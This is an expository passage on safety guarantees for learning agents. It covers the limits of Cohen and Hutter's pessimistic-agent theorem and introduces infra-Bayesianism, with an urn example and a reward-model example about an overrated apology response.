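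The designers don't need to describe E, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, keeping the chance of failure below 5% requires a β of at least 99.99995%. With a β of 95%, the theorem guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a long period at the start can raise w. This doesn't raise c, and a designer can't calculate c for an event that nobody has thought of.

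The theorem assumes that the true world-model is on the list and that the rewards the agent observes stay above some positive minimum. To conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen, the designers must also trust the mentor not to cause it. The agent is intractable except with very simple models. The guarantee also doesn't cover events that have happened before. The apology already makes up 1% of the base policy's responses, and once one has appeared, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent producing more.

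### Infra-Bayesianism

Cohen and Hutter make their first assumption plausible by allowing every computable world-model, which also makes their agent intractable. A practical learner considers fewer models, and the true one is probably not among them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a remedy for the problems Bayesian learning has when the prior leaves out the truth. They now advise against using that sequence as an introduction, and a newer one, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, covers the basics.

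An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe only part of the world, and is represented by the set of all distributions consistent with that description. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set, as in maxmin.

The theory changes how the agent updates. According to adamShimi's informal introduction, its updates don't throw away useful information. In the urn example, the bettor remembers the expected winnings from yellow under each distribution, even after learning that the ball isn't yellow. Choosing blue is then worth the chance of blue plus the chance of yellow, which is 2/3 under every distribution. Choosing red is worth 1/3 plus the chance of yellow, for a total of 1/3 in the worst case, so the bettor still prefers blue, as planned. In Siniscalchi's terms, this keeps the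 plan by letting a case that can no longer happen affect the choice.

A developer could express partial knowledge of a reward model as, for example, the hypothesis that its score is within 1 point of the true reward for any response that makes up at least 5% of base-policy samples, and that every other response is worth between 0 and 10. Under reward model P, the clear answer is then worth at least 7 and the apology at least 0, so the agent picks the clear answer without needing a probability that the apology is overrated.

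But the 1-point limit is an assumption about the reward model's error, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is false. An agent can start with several hypotheses, including looser ones, and learn which fit the data, but the guarantee still requires at least one of them to be true. A hypothesis that allows any scores is certain to be true, but it provides no guarantee.
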